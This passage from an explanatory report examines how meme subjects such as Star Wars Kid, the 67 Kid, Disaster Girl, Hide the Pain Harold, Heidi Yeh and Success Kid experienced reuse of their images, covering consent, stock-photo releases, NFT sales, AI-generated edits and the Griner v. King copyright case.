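Raza also meets Baio in Portland. Baio says he has "enormous regret about posting the video" and would never have posted it if he had known what would follow. Raza told CTV News, in *'Star Wars Kid' reflects on his 2003 viral video, the media circus*, that Baio was a good person whose mistake had serious consequences, and that he "could be like any one of us". Raza's lawyer, François Vigeant, thought the adults involved had shown little empathy.

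Fournier considers Baio more important to the story than the students who leaked the tape. In an interview in the National Film Board of Canada's *Star Wars Kid* press kit (2022), he describes the students' behaviour as ordinary school bullying and Baio as an early example of a now common kind of person, who shares "without thinking" and means no harm. That description fits most of the people who animated memes with Dream Machine in 2024. If Fournier is right, a rule aimed only at malicious users would not cover much of what happened to Raza.

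The film does not show or name the students. Fournier's team wrote to two of the three and got no reply. Raza agreed with leaving them out, because "a youthful mistake should not haunt someone for the rest of their life." He called the right to be forgotten, which would let people have old material about themselves removed or made harder to find, "valuable and important". He added that the devil was in the details. He also compared the way social media companies and data brokers make money from young people's data to child labour. He said the companies collect the data while children are vulnerable, and that it could affect those children much later. He was more hopeful about the students he met at his old school, who seemed more aware of consent than his own classmates had been.

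Unlike Qian, Raza never turned the meme into a job, but he took some control over how others tell his story. He appeared in the film and worked on it as a content consultant. Canadian International Pictures' *Star Wars Kid* lists a commentary track he later recorded for a disc edition, along with a 2026 interview with Fournier. After almost twenty years of living with the meme, he told CTV that nobody has to accept being "defined by something like that".

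### The 67 Kid and SCP-067

The 67 Kid is a boy who says "Ay, 6-7" loudly from the sideline of a basketball game in a YouTube video. The phrase comes from the song "Doot Doot" by the rapper Skrilla, and young people had already made it a meme. Owen (2025) created the Know Your Meme entry *67 Kid* on 21 April 2025.

In mid-August somebody edited his picture to give him glowing blue eyes and a huge open mouth. Users named the result SCP-067, after the SCP Foundation, a collection of horror fiction written by its readers in which each monster has a number. Many versions imitate "analog horror", a genre made to look like disturbing footage from an old videotape. Others pose as "anti-piracy screens", the frightening messages that supposedly appear when someone plays an illegal copy of a game. Know Your Meme's *SCP-067* gives these dates and figures:

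| Date in 2025 | What appeared | Response | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August | Earliest known reposts of the edited picture, on TikTok and X | No figure | None; maker unknown |
| 21 August | First known analog-horror version, on TikTok | Over 53,800 likes in 12 days | None |
| 23 August | X post comparing the picture to an SCP monster | Over 14,000 likes in 10 days | None; reuses the first edit |
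| 24 August | Another analog-horror version, on TikTok | Over 128,200 likes in nine days | None |
| 24 August | TikTok video comparing the edits to a meme in which Mr. Incredible grows more and more sinister | Over 10,000 likes in nine days | None |
| 24 August | Reddit slideshow of the original picture and its edits | Over 1,400 upvotes in nine days | None |
| 31 August | TikTok video of SCP-067 walking down a street at night | Over 3 million likes in two days | Looks AI-made; tagged #ai |

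None of these items has a confirmed AI origin, but the evidence is strongest for the night-walk video. Know Your Meme calls it "seemingly" AI-generated and reproduces the uploader's caption, which includes the tag #ai. Uploaders usually know how they made a clip, so the tag is fairly good evidence. It isn't proof, because it appears among tags such as #viral and #fyp, which people add to attract viewers, and nobody has identified the software. The still pictures could have come from a generator or an ordinary photo editor. Their style doesn't show which, because people were drawing gaping mouths onto faces long before generators existed.

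After two days, the night-walk clip had more than 20 times as many likes as the most popular earlier version had after nine. Movement, the account's existing audience or TikTok's recommendations may have helped, but one clip isn't enough to tell which mattered.

The account that posted it is called @the67kidsdad, but a stranger could easily have chosen that name as a joke, so it isn't evidence that the boy's father runs the account. Know Your Meme doesn't quote the boy or his family on SCP-067, and no verified statement from them seems to be available. That doesn't mean they don't mind, since Raza said nothing in public for ten years after the worst period of his life.

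Unlike the Scumbag Steve captions, SCP-067 makes no believable claim about the person shown, since nobody will think the boy has glowing eyes or haunts streets at night. The more likely risk, which Raza also faced, is that other children will use the joke against him in person. Portraying a child as a monster can also be a way of calling him ugly, much as many Little Fatty posters were jokes about a boy's weight. We don't know whether any of this has happened to the 67 Kid, and we can't tell from the number of likes.

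### Skill, cost and realism since 2003

In 2003 a good edit took practice. Qian could tell skilled edits from poor ones and complained about the poor ones, and the man who made Raza's pole glow worked for a game company. Today a user can upload one picture, type a sentence and get a moving figure. How much work went into the night-walk video is unknown, but it could have taken little.

Coonan reported that most software in China in 2006 was pirated, so people could already practise on Qian's face with a professional program that cost them almost nothing. Still images didn't take long to make either, as the Jim Carrey posters showed. The large saving is in video. Dube could add light to Raza's movements, and others could change the background, but they depended on what Raza had done in front of the camera. To make him do anything else, someone had to build a digital figure of him, as the makers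 of the *Tony Hawk* game did with a studio's staff and budget. People editing Qian had only a photo, so they were unlikely to make him walk. The night-walk clip appears to give the 67 Kid a walk that no camera recorded.

More realistic tools have not yet led to more deception in these cases. Qian's face on the Mona Lisa fooled nobody, and neither does SCP-067, because both jokes depend on viewers seeing that the picture is impossible. But the software that shows a monster walking down a convincing street could show an ordinary-looking boy there instead, and viewers would no longer have a gaping mouth as a sign that the scene is fake. Sexual edits are the most serious example. The ones Qian hated were humiliating even as obvious paste-ups, and realistic generated sexual images of a child are worse.

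Much else is the same as in 2003. The boys became known by nicknames that strangers gave them, and there is no sign that anyone asked them or their parents before making the edits. The people who make such edits are still hard to find. If the 67 Kid's family wanted to take legal action over SCP-067, they would first have to learn who made it, which Qian's family never managed to do in their case.

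## Disaster Girl: a family that accepted the edits and sold the photo

Zoë Roth, the child in the Disaster Girl photo, was four when her father took it, much younger than Qian or Raza in their pictures. Her family mostly enjoyed strangers' edits of it. In 2021, when she was 21, they sold a digital token of the photo for cryptocurrency worth more than $400,000. In interviews over nine years, Roth has accepted much less reuse of her image than this might suggest, although she is an obvious example for anyone who argues that meme subjects have agreed to it.

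### The photo and the contest

In January 2005, the fire department in Mebane, North Carolina, burned down a donated house as a training exercise. Neighbours came to watch, and firefighters let children hold the hose. Dave Roth, an amateur photographer with a new digital camera, brought his son and daughter and took 20 or 30 pictures. One of his daughter became the Disaster Girl photo. He told The Daily Tar Heel, the student newspaper at her university, that he had no master plan and that she "just happens to have this great look on her face."

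Roth dates the photo to 2005, though some accounts date it to January 2004. Refinery29 gave 2004 in a 2016 interview with the family, and Roth corrected an interviewer who repeated it in Know Your Meme's *Zoe Roth Explains What It Was Like Growing Up As “Disaster Girl”* (2020). Her age supports 2005. In the podcast episode *zoë roth the disaster girl* (Sixteenth Minute, 2025), she said she was "four, about to turn five" at the fire. She was 16 in July 2016 and 21 in April 2021, which fits a fifth birthday in early 2005 rather than 2004.

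According to Know Your Meme's *Disaster Girl*, Dave Roth uploaded the picture to the photo-sharing site Zooomr in January 2007 under the title "Firestarter". That November he entered it in JPG Magazine's "Emotion Capture" contest and won $100, a subscription and a place in the February/March 2008 issue. He handed Zoë the magazine without telling her what was in it, and she took it to school the next day.

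The magazine also put the photo on its website, and the family thinks people copied it from there. Later in 2008, a Zooomr acquaintance told Dave Roth that the photo was in a Photoshop contest. Users were pasting Zoë in front of the last dinosaurs, the sinking Titanic, Hiroshima and the attacks of 11 September 2001, always suggesting that she had caused the disaster. Her father used the edits to teach her history. Captions on the original photo, such as "They didn't give me a Barbie so I gave them a barbecue," became common later.

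Like the SCP-067 pictures, these edits were not believable as claims about the child. Roth also looked different as she grew up. She told Know Your Meme that she was "pretty much unrecognizable" and had been able to live a normal life. Boston and Raza could not say the same in the months after their pictures spread.

### What Zoë Roth has said

At 16, Roth already objected to some versions. She told Refinery29 that an edit that put her face on Hitler's body made her "a little uncomfortable", and she disliked a caption about not being able to wave a Confederate flag. But she also had favourites, and hoped the meme might somehow help her pay for college.

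In the 2020 interview she said she liked her meme and would not change anything that had happened. She was pleased that someone had added the words "racists beware" to the photo during that summer's protests. Hate groups had also used it, "which I never condone but also know that I can't control," she said. She was less comfortable with people taking pictures from her current Instagram account for articles and videos without asking, which she found weird, though she had come to terms with it.

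Roth was most positive around the time of the sale. Before the auction, she called it "a cool way to take some ownership of the meme" in Know Your Meme's *Zoe Roth Of The ‘Disaster Girl’ Meme Slated To Release One-Of-One NFT*. Afterwards, she told Ellis, a student journalist, that the sale showed the family had "some sort of control". In the New York Times report *The world knows her as 'Disaster Girl'* (Fazio, 2021), she said she loved seeing how creative people were, but that people in memes "didn't really have a choice in it."

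By 2025 she no longer talked about gaining control of the photo. On Sixteenth Minute, she said the sale had "not really" given her any. Anyone could still print the photo on a shirt or put horrifying text on it. "We still don't have control over it, but at least we finally got paid," she said. This is probably better evidence of her view than the 2021 interviews, because she had no auction to promote and had seen what changed after the sale.

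By then, her main frustration was with search results. She works as a technology researcher, and people who look her up find the meme before her work. When she gave her first webinar, after a sleepless night, the first comment asked whether she was the Zoë Roth from the meme. A stranger in a bar once asked her the same thing, and she said no and walked away. In a 2025 update, Know Your Meme declared "mission accomplished" on her wish to push the meme to the second page of results, but on the podcast that year she was still calling the problem "the burden of my life".

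Roth does not appear to have commented publicly on AI versions of the photo. The podcast came out eight months after people animated it with Dream Machine, but the host didn't ask about AI and Roth didn't bring it up, so her silence is little evidence of what she thinks.

### Uses the family allowed and refused

The family let a Polish group use the photo in a campaign for an endangered language. Dave Roth refused to sell permanent rights to a man in Spain, telling Refinery29 that he would rather "hold on to it and protect it."

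Their largest deal before the NFT was with FuckJerry, an Instagram meme account that had become a business. In 2016 FuckJerry put the photo in the card game What Do You Meme?, and Roth later said it had the rights to physical products for five years. She and her father negotiated without a lawyer or an agent, and in 2025 she called the agreement "not a great deal". It was the first time anyone had paid them for using the picture, so UNC Alumni, her university's alumni magazine, was wrong to report in 2021 that the family had never been paid before the NFT.

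Other people sold goods with the photo on them without asking. Dave Roth had a small online shop of his own, but the family had no lawyers and saw little point in asking strangers to take things down, so the continued unlicensed sales aren't evidence that the Roths approved.

### The sale for 180 ether

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique entry on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that records who owns the token. NPR's *'Disaster Girl,' The Stuff Of Memes, Sells For Nearly $500,000 As NFT* (2021) explains that a $10 bill is fungible because it can be swapped for two $5 bills, whereas no other token can replace a particular NFT. The token doesn't usually contain the picture, only a link to a file stored elsewhere. Lantagne (2022), in *Of Disaster Girl and Everydays*, compares the token to a coat-check receipt. If the file disappears, the buyer may have only a broken link.

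In February 2021 someone emailed Roth that an NFT of the photo could bring in six figures. She and her father suspected a scam. She turned down people who offered to handle the sale and give the family 10% of the money. She asked other meme subjects for advice, including Kyle Craven of Bad Luck Brian, who told her that selling was "the only thing that memes can do to take control." Laney Griner, the mother of Success Kid, put her in touch with a manager and a lawyer.

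They listed the token on Foundation, an invitation-only marketplace, at 6 p.m. on 16 April. The first bid started a 24-hour countdown, and any bid in the last 15 minutes added another 15 minutes. Minutes before the scheduled end, the top bid was around $25,000. Bidders then kept extending the auction for about an hour, while Roth seated customers at the restaurant where she worked. The winner, 3F Music, a music studio in Dubai, paid 180 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

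For that, 3F Music got the token and the ability to resell it. A finance professor told Ellis that only one person would have "the bragging rights". According to Lantagne, a sale under Foundation's terms transfers no copyright. Fazio and Ellis report that the Roths kept the copyright and would receive 10% of any resale. So the studio could neither stop anyone from posting the photo nor license it to an advertiser, and it acquired no rights over Roth's face.

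Dollar figures for the sale differ mainly because the price of ether kept changing. The 180 ether was worth about $430,000 (roughly $2,390 each) when the sale closed and more than $495,000 ($2,750 each) by 29 April, when Fazio's report appeared. Headlines rounded the later figure up to $500,000. UNC Alumni gives about $400,000, which matches its figure of $2,200 per ether at the time of listing.

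The four members of the family shared the money equally. In 2021 Roth planned to pay off her student loans and give some of the money to charity, but in 2025 she said it was still untouched in a crypto wallet.

### Other meme NFTs in 2021

The dollar figures for other sales have similar problems. Entrepreneur reported that Bad Luck Brian sold for $36,134, while nft now gives $37,442 for the same 20 ether. *Six viral memes and how their owners cashed in* (Maclean's, 2021) gives $47,000, apparently in Canadian dollars. In the table below, the price for Overly Attached Girlfriend comes from Lantagne, and the price for Side Eyeing Chloe comes from Plotek's *Pamiętacie tę dziewczynkę z mema?*, an article on a Polish celebrity news site.

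| Meme | Seller | Price in US dollars | Who made the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Luck Brian | Kyle Craven, the person shown | About $36,000 | Someone else; Craven did not hold the copyright |
| Overly Attached Girlfriend | Laina Morris, the person shown | About $411,000 | Morris, who held the copyright |
| Side Eyeing Chloe | The child's parents | About $74,000 | Her mother |
| Success Kid | The child's family | No reliable figure | His mother |

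Under copyright law, the money would normally go to the photographer, but Lantagne points out that NFT buyers treated the person in the picture as the owner. Anyone could make an NFT of any file without proving they had rights to it, so a sale did not show that the seller owned the picture. Craven may have had the photographer's permission. Without permission, uploading the file could infringe copyright because it makes a copy, but selling the token arguably would not. No court had ruled on this when Lantagne wrote.

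Side Eyeing Chloe shows why it matters who decides to sell. In 2013 a mother filmed her two-year-old's sceptical look at the news of a surprise trip to Disneyland. Plotek relays an interview in which the mother says that money from the meme covered rent, bills and food. She adds that she published many videos of her daughters without asking them and now wonders whether that was right. According to The Tab's *Guys, Side Eye Chloe who went to Disneyland is a teenager now* (2026), the girl has over 600,000 Instagram followers, on accounts that a parent monitors. She may well enjoy the attention as a teenager, but that doesn't show that she agreed to the video at two or to the sale at about ten.

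### Did selling the photo mean agreeing to any reuse?

Roth's case is harder because she was an adult when she sold the token, took advice first, and has often said that she likes the meme. She also had a financial reason to want people to keep sharing it. Lantagne argues that a traditional licence makes money by restricting copies, while an NFT of a meme becomes more valuable as more people share the picture.

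FuckJerry paid for a licence, so that deal is good evidence that the Roths agreed to printed products for five years. But 3F Music received no licence with its purchase, and the people who edit the photo were not part of the sale. They had been editing it for more than twelve years by then and would have continued if Zoë Roth had refused to sell. If taking 3F Music's money counted as consent to the edits, a meme subject could object only by turning down a rare chance to be paid, and the edits would go on anyway.

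The copyright belonged to Dave Roth, not his daughter. She may have separate rights over her likeness, which Lantagne thinks might block its use in product advertising but would generally not stop the meme from circulating. The sale did not change who held the copyright or any likeness rights.

Her interviews are a better guide to what she accepts. Generating a picture of the four-year-old smiling at another sinking ship is close to the edits she enjoys, although she hasn't said what she thinks of AI versions. Putting her face on Hitler's body repeats something that bothered her at 16. Generating scenes with the adult Roth is a different case, because she never sold or licensed pictures of her present self and was uneasy when people merely copied them from Instagram.

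## People who had signed a release: Hide the Pain Harold, Distracted Boyfriend and Heidi Yeh

András Arató (Hide the Pain Harold), the couple in Distracted Boyfriend and the Taiwanese model Heidi Yeh posed for pictures that they knew someone would sell or publish, whereas Zoë Roth had not agreed to anything when her father photographed her at the fire. These models are the meme subjects most likely to have consented to reuse, but their pictures were used in ways that went beyond what they had agreed to. Yeh says hers ended her modelling career.

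### What a release permits

A model release is a signed agreement in which the person in a photo permits stated uses of it. Photographers generally need one to sell a picture for advertising. Many sell through a stock agency, which keeps a library of pictures and licenses them to customers. The customer never deals with the person in the photo.

The current standard licence from Getty Images (2026), a large stock agency, gives customers a lot of freedom, with some limits that protect the people shown:

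| What a customer does with a model-released photo | Position under the licence |
|---|---|
| Alters it for an advertisement | Allowed; the royalty-free version has no limit on time, place or medium |
| Uses it with a subject that is "unflattering or unduly controversial to a reasonable person" | Allowed with a notice such as "Stock photo. Posed by model." |
| Uses it in pornography or to defame someone | Forbidden |
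| Lets others download the picture by itself | Forbidden |
| Edits it with AI | Allowed for "any permitted editing" |
| Trains or fine-tunes an AI system on it | Forbidden unless Getty agrees in writing and the customer pays extra |

A website that offers a stock photo for anyone to caption would probably break the rule on downloads. But most people who make memes never bought a licence, so they haven't accepted its limits or received its permissions.

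Getty Images does not "represent or warrant that consent has been obtained" for AI training from the people in its pictures. The photography news site Inside Imaging pointed out that releases had rarely mentioned biometric data, such as measurements of a face, so signing one did not necessarily allow an AI system to analyse the signer's features. In March 2022, Getty introduced an "Enhanced Model Release" that asks for this permission. Vice's *You can now sign away rights to your biometric data* quoted a critic who called it "a pretty huge rights grab".

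In a privacy notice for models, Getty Images (2022) lists AI training as a use only for people who signed a release covering sensitive data, such as biometric data or ethnic origin. They may be able to withdraw that consent, depending on where they live, but this does not make earlier uses unlawful, and Getty may keep selling the pictures.

Arató, Yeh and the Distracted Boyfriend couple all posed years before the enhanced form existed, so Getty's terms are a guide to current practice but not to the contracts for their pictures.

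### Hide the Pain Harold

Arató, a retired electrical engineer in Budapest, never planned to become a model. A photographer saw his holiday selfies online, invited him to a trial shoot and took hundreds of photos over the following months. In Know Your Meme's interview *András Arató Shares His Story Of Becoming "Hide The Pain Harold"*, Arató says he knew what stock photos were for. He expected the ones of him as a doctor to appear on a hospital's website and the ones of him as a professor on a university's.

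He later ran an image search to see where the photos had been used, and found that strangers had made memes portraying him as a man who smiles to hide his pain. He called it "a scary experience". He wanted to withdraw every picture but could not, because he had agreed in writing to their use.

That agreement ruled out political, religious and sexual uses. The makers of the early memes ignored those limits, which is the main reason he gives for disliking the memes. He also notes that they had not paid for the pictures. The release prevented him from taking the photos off the market, but its restrictions did not stop strangers who had signed no contract.

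Arató took up the role because fake pages, some with hundreds of thousands of followers, were using his photos and the name "Hide the Pain Harold", and he had no say in what they posted. He decided that if others could profit from his popularity, he could too. He identified himself publicly in 2016 and opened his own Facebook and Instagram pages. He gave many interviews, mostly unpaid. These led to paid work, mainly in commercials, some for leading international companies. He also appeared in the Hungarian version of *The Masked Singer* and gave a TEDx talk in Kyiv. His friends enjoy the memes, but his son hates seeing them.

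He now enjoys nearly all of the memes. His favourites put him into famous artworks, such as a Mount Rushmore on which all four presidents have his face, and a version of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* in which he is both Adam and the angels. Michelangelo's painting is religious, so that edit arguably breaks his own ban on religious uses. His written terms are a poor guide to what bothers him, at least now that he has embraced the character.

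Arató has also agreed to an AI version of himself. For an April Fool's Day campaign, apparently in 2022, the video company Colossyan built a "digital twin" of him that delivered personalised messages. The company describes the process in HackerNoon's *No lights, No camera, ACTION!*. Arató went to a studio and recorded sentences chosen to cover all the sounds the system needed. Software modelled his facial expressions, and another company's tool cloned his voice. Users then entered their own name and a friend's and picked one of several scripts. In one, the twin hands Harold's role to the friend so that Harold can retire.

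Arató said his twin could work around the clock and speak more than 60 languages, and added, "I wish I had done it sooner." The quote comes from an advertisement for the company, so it isn't strong evidence of what he thinks about AI likenesses in general. He took part in this one, and users could only choose among scripts that the company had written. He does not appear to have commented publicly on AI versions of him made by strangers.

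### Distracted Boyfriend

Antonio Guillem, a photographer from Barcelona, took the Distracted Boyfriend picture in Girona in mid-2015. He told Wired that he and the models wanted to show infidelity "in a playful and fun way". The models playing the couple go by the stage names "Mario" and "Laura". People in the street stopped to watch and laugh, and Laura, who had to look hurt, found it hard to keep a serious face. Guillem put the photo on the stock site Shutterstock with the description "Disloyal man walking with his girlfriend and looking amazed at another seductive girl".

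In the first known meme version, from January 2017, a Turkish Facebook group for progressive rock labelled the man as Phil Collins and the other woman as pop music. The format spread widely that August. Mario and Laura found out when people posted the memes on their social media accounts, and they told Guillem. He said to The Guardian that until recently he "didn't even know what a meme is".

Guillem said that anyone who used the picture without buying a licence was acting illegally. But he saw these users as "a group of people doing it in good faith" and would take no action except in extreme cases where the good faith was missing. He could still change his mind and enforce his copyright, and he couldn't waive the models' rights over their faces.

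The models seem to have taken the meme well. New York magazine used the quote "People have a lot of imagination!" as the headline of its interview with them, and Insider quoted Laura in its headline as saying that everyone "has been the girl in the red dress". Both interviews date from August 2017, when the jokes were mostly labels such as "capitalism" and "socialism". Nobody could mistake such a label for a claim about Mario's private life, and the models had already posed as an unfaithful man and his girlfriend.

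In 2018 Sweden's advertising ombudsman found that the internet provider Bahnhof had broken rules against gender discrimination by using the Distracted Boyfriend meme in a job advertisement. In 2019 the Hungarian government used another stock photo of Mario and Laura to promote having children, and people mocked the choice because they knew Mario as the unfaithful boyfriend from the meme.

Guillem's test of good faith is also harder to apply to generated video. In 2017, users who wanted to tell a longer story about the trio could only use other pictures he had taken at the same shoot. In the 2024 clip, Dream Machine generated the next few seconds of the scene. The person who posted it probably meant no harm, but Mario had agreed to play a man looking at another woman, and one viewer saw the man in the clip as a stalker.

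### Heidi Yeh

Yeh posed in 2012 as the mother in an advertisement for a Taiwanese cosmetic surgery clinic. It showed two attractive parents with three children, whose eyes and noses had been altered to look small and flat. According to the joke in the caption, the parents' only remaining worry would be "how to explain it to the kids." In *'Can't hide it forever'*, a 2015 interview by Sui for the BBC, Yeh said the contract between her modelling agency and the Taipei office of the advertising agency J Walter Thompson (JWT) allowed the advertisement to be used only in newspapers and magazines, and only for that clinic.

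JWT later posted the picture on its own Facebook page and let a second clinic, Simple Beauty, put it on the clinic's website. The picture then spread with a new caption, "Plastic surgery - you can't hide it forever."

A false story did more damage. In June 2004 a newspaper in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, published a story about a man who sued his wife after she gave birth to an "ugly" daughter and admitted she had had surgery. According to Know Your Meme's *Ugly Children Lawsuit Hoax*, the paper was known for printing urban legends without checking them. In 2012 someone paired the story with the advertisement. It returned in November 2013 on the websites of the New York Post, the Daily Mail and the Mirror, among others, and some of these outlets believed it at first.

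Yeh, who had worked on advertisements for companies such as KFC, said she had never had plastic surgery. Clients asked whether she was the woman in the picture, didn't believe her denials, and offered her only small roles. She estimated her lost earnings at NT$4 million (about $123,000). Her boyfriend's friends asked her about the story, and she suspected that he left her partly out of embarrassment. Some people online accused her of trying to relaunch her career.

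Yeh's case shows that words alone can harm a meme subject. The children's faces had been altered, and one girl's mother said her daughter was disappointed by how she looked, but none of the reports suggests that anyone altered Yeh's face. The story needed only a real photograph of her and a few paragraphs of text. Readers of the original advertisement could tell that she was a model playing a part, but the story presented her as a real wife who had deceived her husband. Unlike the Bad Luck Brian captions, it was believable, and the altered children seemed to confirm it. A language model could now write a similar story in seconds.

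A licence like Getty's would require a customer who used such a photo in connection with an unflattering subject to add a notice that the people in it were models. The notice might have helped Yeh if people had kept it when they reposted the picture.

### The dispute over Yeh's contract

In October 2015, Yeh held a press conference with a Taipei city councillor and threatened to sue JWT and the clinic for NT$5 million. She said she mainly wanted to correct the record and make the companies accept responsibility. She had asked them many times to take the picture down, and said they did so only shortly before the press conference.

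JWT replied that it owned the copyright and so could edit and use the photo. Yeh's lawyer, Chang Yu-chi, accepted that JWT had the copyright and could edit the picture, but said the contract did not let JWT pass it to another company or use it online. If Yeh described the contract correctly, Chang has the better argument, because a copyright owner can still promise to use a picture in only one way. JWT also said that "no-one controls the internet", which is a fair point about the tabloid story, which JWT did not write, but a weak one about its own Facebook page. The clinic said it had followed proper procedures to obtain the rights.

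Both companies threatened to sue Yeh in return and demanded a public apology. It is unclear whether anyone went to court. Know Your Meme refers to a "lawsuit", but Adweek read the BBC interview as implying that she had not yet filed one, and there seems to be no public report of a ruling or settlement. A later account by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, from about 2020, gives no legal outcome either. By then Yeh had returned to her home county of Nantou, was raising a son, and said she modelled only for her family's shop.

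### When nobody took the new picture

A release normally covers the pictures from a particular session. In its notice to models, Getty Images defines the material as recordings "taken of you as part of the Photoshoot". A generated scene is not one of those recordings, even if the person in it is recognisable. The notice's list of uses includes advertising and, for those who signed the wider form, AI training, but it does not mention making new pictures of the person, which is a different use from training.

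Getty Images lets customers use AI for permitted edits, which presumably include changing the colour of Laura's shirt. Animating the same photo so that Mario walks after the other woman adds movements he never made, and the licence doesn't clearly distinguish this from a permitted edit. Getty's promise that a picture won't violate anyone's privacy or publicity rights applies only to the picture as delivered, so a customer who animates it takes on that risk. The customer also loses the right to use the photo in an AI tool if the tool's owner starts using the photo for its own purposes.

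It is also easier to train an add-on model to depict a stock model than someone known from a single photo, because stock shoots can produce hundreds of pictures, as Arató's did. Getty requires anyone who licenses its pictures to get written permission before training an add-on model on them, but someone who copied the pictures from the web would never see that rule.

Arató's digital twin is the clearest example here of someone consenting to new content that no camera recorded. Colossyan held a new session with him to create the twin, rather than relying on his old stock release, and limited what users could make it say. A stranger who generates content showing Harold at a political rally has no such permission, and Arató had ruled out that use even for paying customers.

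The false story about Yeh lacked only a photo of her from before the supposed surgery, and a generator could make one. Her lawyer accepted that JWT could edit the advertisement, but that can hardly be read as permission to make a new picture of her with a different nose.

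## Success Kid: what a photographer's copyright can stop

András Arató and Heidi Yeh could rely only on their contracts, because other people owned the copyright in their pictures. Laney Griner took the Success Kid photo herself and owned the copyright, so she could sue people she had no contract with. In 2020 the campaign committee of Steve King, a Republican congressman from Iowa, used the picture of her son Sam to ask for donations. Griner sued for copyright infringement and won $750, but Sam's claim over the use of his face failed.

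### The photo and its licences

Griner photographed Sam on a beach on 26 August 2007, when he was 11 months old and eating sand. She didn't pose him, and later said she got the picture "by lucky chance". She posted it on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and some months later learned that strangers were copying it and adding captions such as "I hate sandcastles". At first she asked them to stop, but she relented when a new version spread in which Sam raises his fist to celebrate a small, unexpected success.

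She registered the copyright in February 2012. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Griner v. King* (Benton, 2024), she licensed the template to companies including Virgin Mobile, Vitamin Water, Microsoft and Coca-Cola, which used versions of it in advertisements. She didn't charge people who only wanted to make jokes. *Will “Success Kid” Owner Continue to Succeed on Appeal in Copyright Dispute?*, a commentary by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, notes that she even published instructions for making a Success Kid meme.

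Griner wrote online that anyone who wanted to advertise with Success Kid should pay her, but that she would not act against someone who "isn't trying to profit from it or promote something dangerous." She didn't enforce this policy strictly. King's lawyers later listed restaurants, a beard-oil seller, politicians and others who had used the picture without a licence, and said she had responded with approval or indifference.

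### "FUND OUR MEMES!!!"

In January 2020 a contractor for King's committee copied Sam's figure, probably from Imgflip or a similar site, and placed it in front of an image of the US Capitol with the words "FUND OUR MEMES!!!" In the post, the committee asked supporters to "throw us a few dollars to make sure the memes keep flowing" and linked to a donation page. Griner's lawyer demanded its removal. The committee took it down within hours and apologised two days later. Its lawyers said the post had raised $28.92 at most.

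The two sides could not agree on a settlement for the use that had already happened, and the Griners sued that December. Shortly before the trial the defence offered $15,000, which Griner turned down. In November 2022 a jury in Iowa reached these verdicts:

| Claim | King's committee | King himself |
|---|---|---|
| Laney Griner: copyright infringement | Infringed, but innocently; $750 in damages | Did not infringe |
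| Sam Griner: invasion of privacy | Not liable | Not liable |

"Innocently" means that the committee did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so. The law lets a court award as little as $200 in such cases, but the defence never asked for the jury to be told this, so the jury had to award at least $750. Neither side recovered its lawyers' fees. In the blog post *Meme Law Alert! Meme Use In Political Ad Isn’t Fair Use*, law professor Goldman thinks that both sides probably lost a lot of money and wonders whether Griner cared more about winning than being paid. The trial judge, C.J. Williams, was unsure whether Griner would have sued over this kind of use by someone other than King.

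### Why the post was not fair use

The committee appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, and lost on 7 June 2024. Its main defence was fair use, which lets people use a copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market.

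On the first factor, the committee said it had only made a meme, as people do with Success Kid billions of times. Benton replied that "everyone else is doing it" was not a compelling justification, especially as the vast majority of those uses are non-commercial. The committee's post was purely commercial because it asked for donations.

The Supreme Court had made such uses harder to defend a year earlier, in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. Under the ruling, a new meaning alone is not enough to win the first fair-use factor if the new use is commercial and has much the same purpose as the original.

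A mother's snapshot and a fundraising post seem to have different purposes, but Benton concluded that they had the same one because Griner had registered the copyright to control commercial use of the meme. This reasoning is weak, because many owners register for that reason, and almost any unlicensed advertisement would then share the original's purpose. Goldman also points out that the court disregarded the cropping, the new background and the headline when it assessed how much the committee had changed the picture. The committee might have lost anyway, since it never explained why it needed this photo.

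The committee conceded the second factor. The court found that the committee had taken the "heart" of the photo, Sam himself, so leaving out the beach did not help it on the third. The fourth favoured neither side. Requests for licences had already fallen before the post appeared, but a jury could reasonably think that an association with King would drive some customers away.

Benton also remarked that noncommercial memes "are often fair use", though the court didn't have to decide that point. Goldman concludes from the opinion that using a meme noncommercially is probably fair use, but using it in an advertisement isn't. If he is right, King could have used Success Kid to promote his politics as long as he didn't ask for money.

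That rule doesn't cover some of the uses a parent may mind most. Griner could recall making only one formal complaint to a website about a version of the meme, to Twitter in 2012, over a caption that sexualised the baby. People can post such captions without earning anything from them. Copyright also takes little account of whether a use is offensive. The defence wanted to show that Griner had tolerated distasteful versions, including one that linked Success Kid to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon the defence called an emblem of the far-right "alt-right" movement. Benton held that any moral indignation Griner felt was irrelevant to infringement.

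### Did encouraging memes give permission?

The committee also argued that Griner had given it an implied licence, which is permission inferred from a rights holder's conduct. She had published instructions, praised other people's versions and made at least four of her own. The committee said she could not encourage everyone to use the photo, which made it more valuable to advertisers, and then choose one user to sue.

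According to Dorsey & Whitney, her lawyer compared her at the appeal hearing to musicians who let Instagram users play their songs for free but charge for commercial use. One judge wondered what would be left of copyright law in the internet age if an image's wide use as a meme created a licence.

The appeals court did not decide the question. Under the test it cited, someone must ask for a work, and the creator must make it, deliver it to them and intend them to copy and distribute it. Griner had taken the photo for herself, more than twelve years before the committee used it. The defence lawyer admitted at trial that he could not meet the test, saying "I think we'll concede that". Benton therefore held that the committee had given up the argument.

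Williams had examined it more closely before the trial, using a looser test of whether the two sides' conduct shows a shared understanding. He found none, because Griner and the committee had not been in contact before the post. He also rejected the idea that an owner could license a whole class of strangers without such an understanding. Even if an owner could, he wrote, the evidence showed that Griner charged people to use the photo in advertisements. He let the jury consider the related argument that she had abandoned her copyright altogether, and the jury rejected it by finding the committee liable.

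King's side then petitioned the US Supreme Court, again arguing that Griner had granted an implied licence by encouraging people to use the photo (Bloomberg Law, *Justices Reject Ex-Rep. King’s ‘Success Kid’ Meme Copyright Spat*, 2025). The Court declined to hear the case on 21 January 2025 (Brittain, *US Supreme Court rejects ex-lawmaker Steve King's appeal*, Reuters, 2025). That left the judgment in place but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

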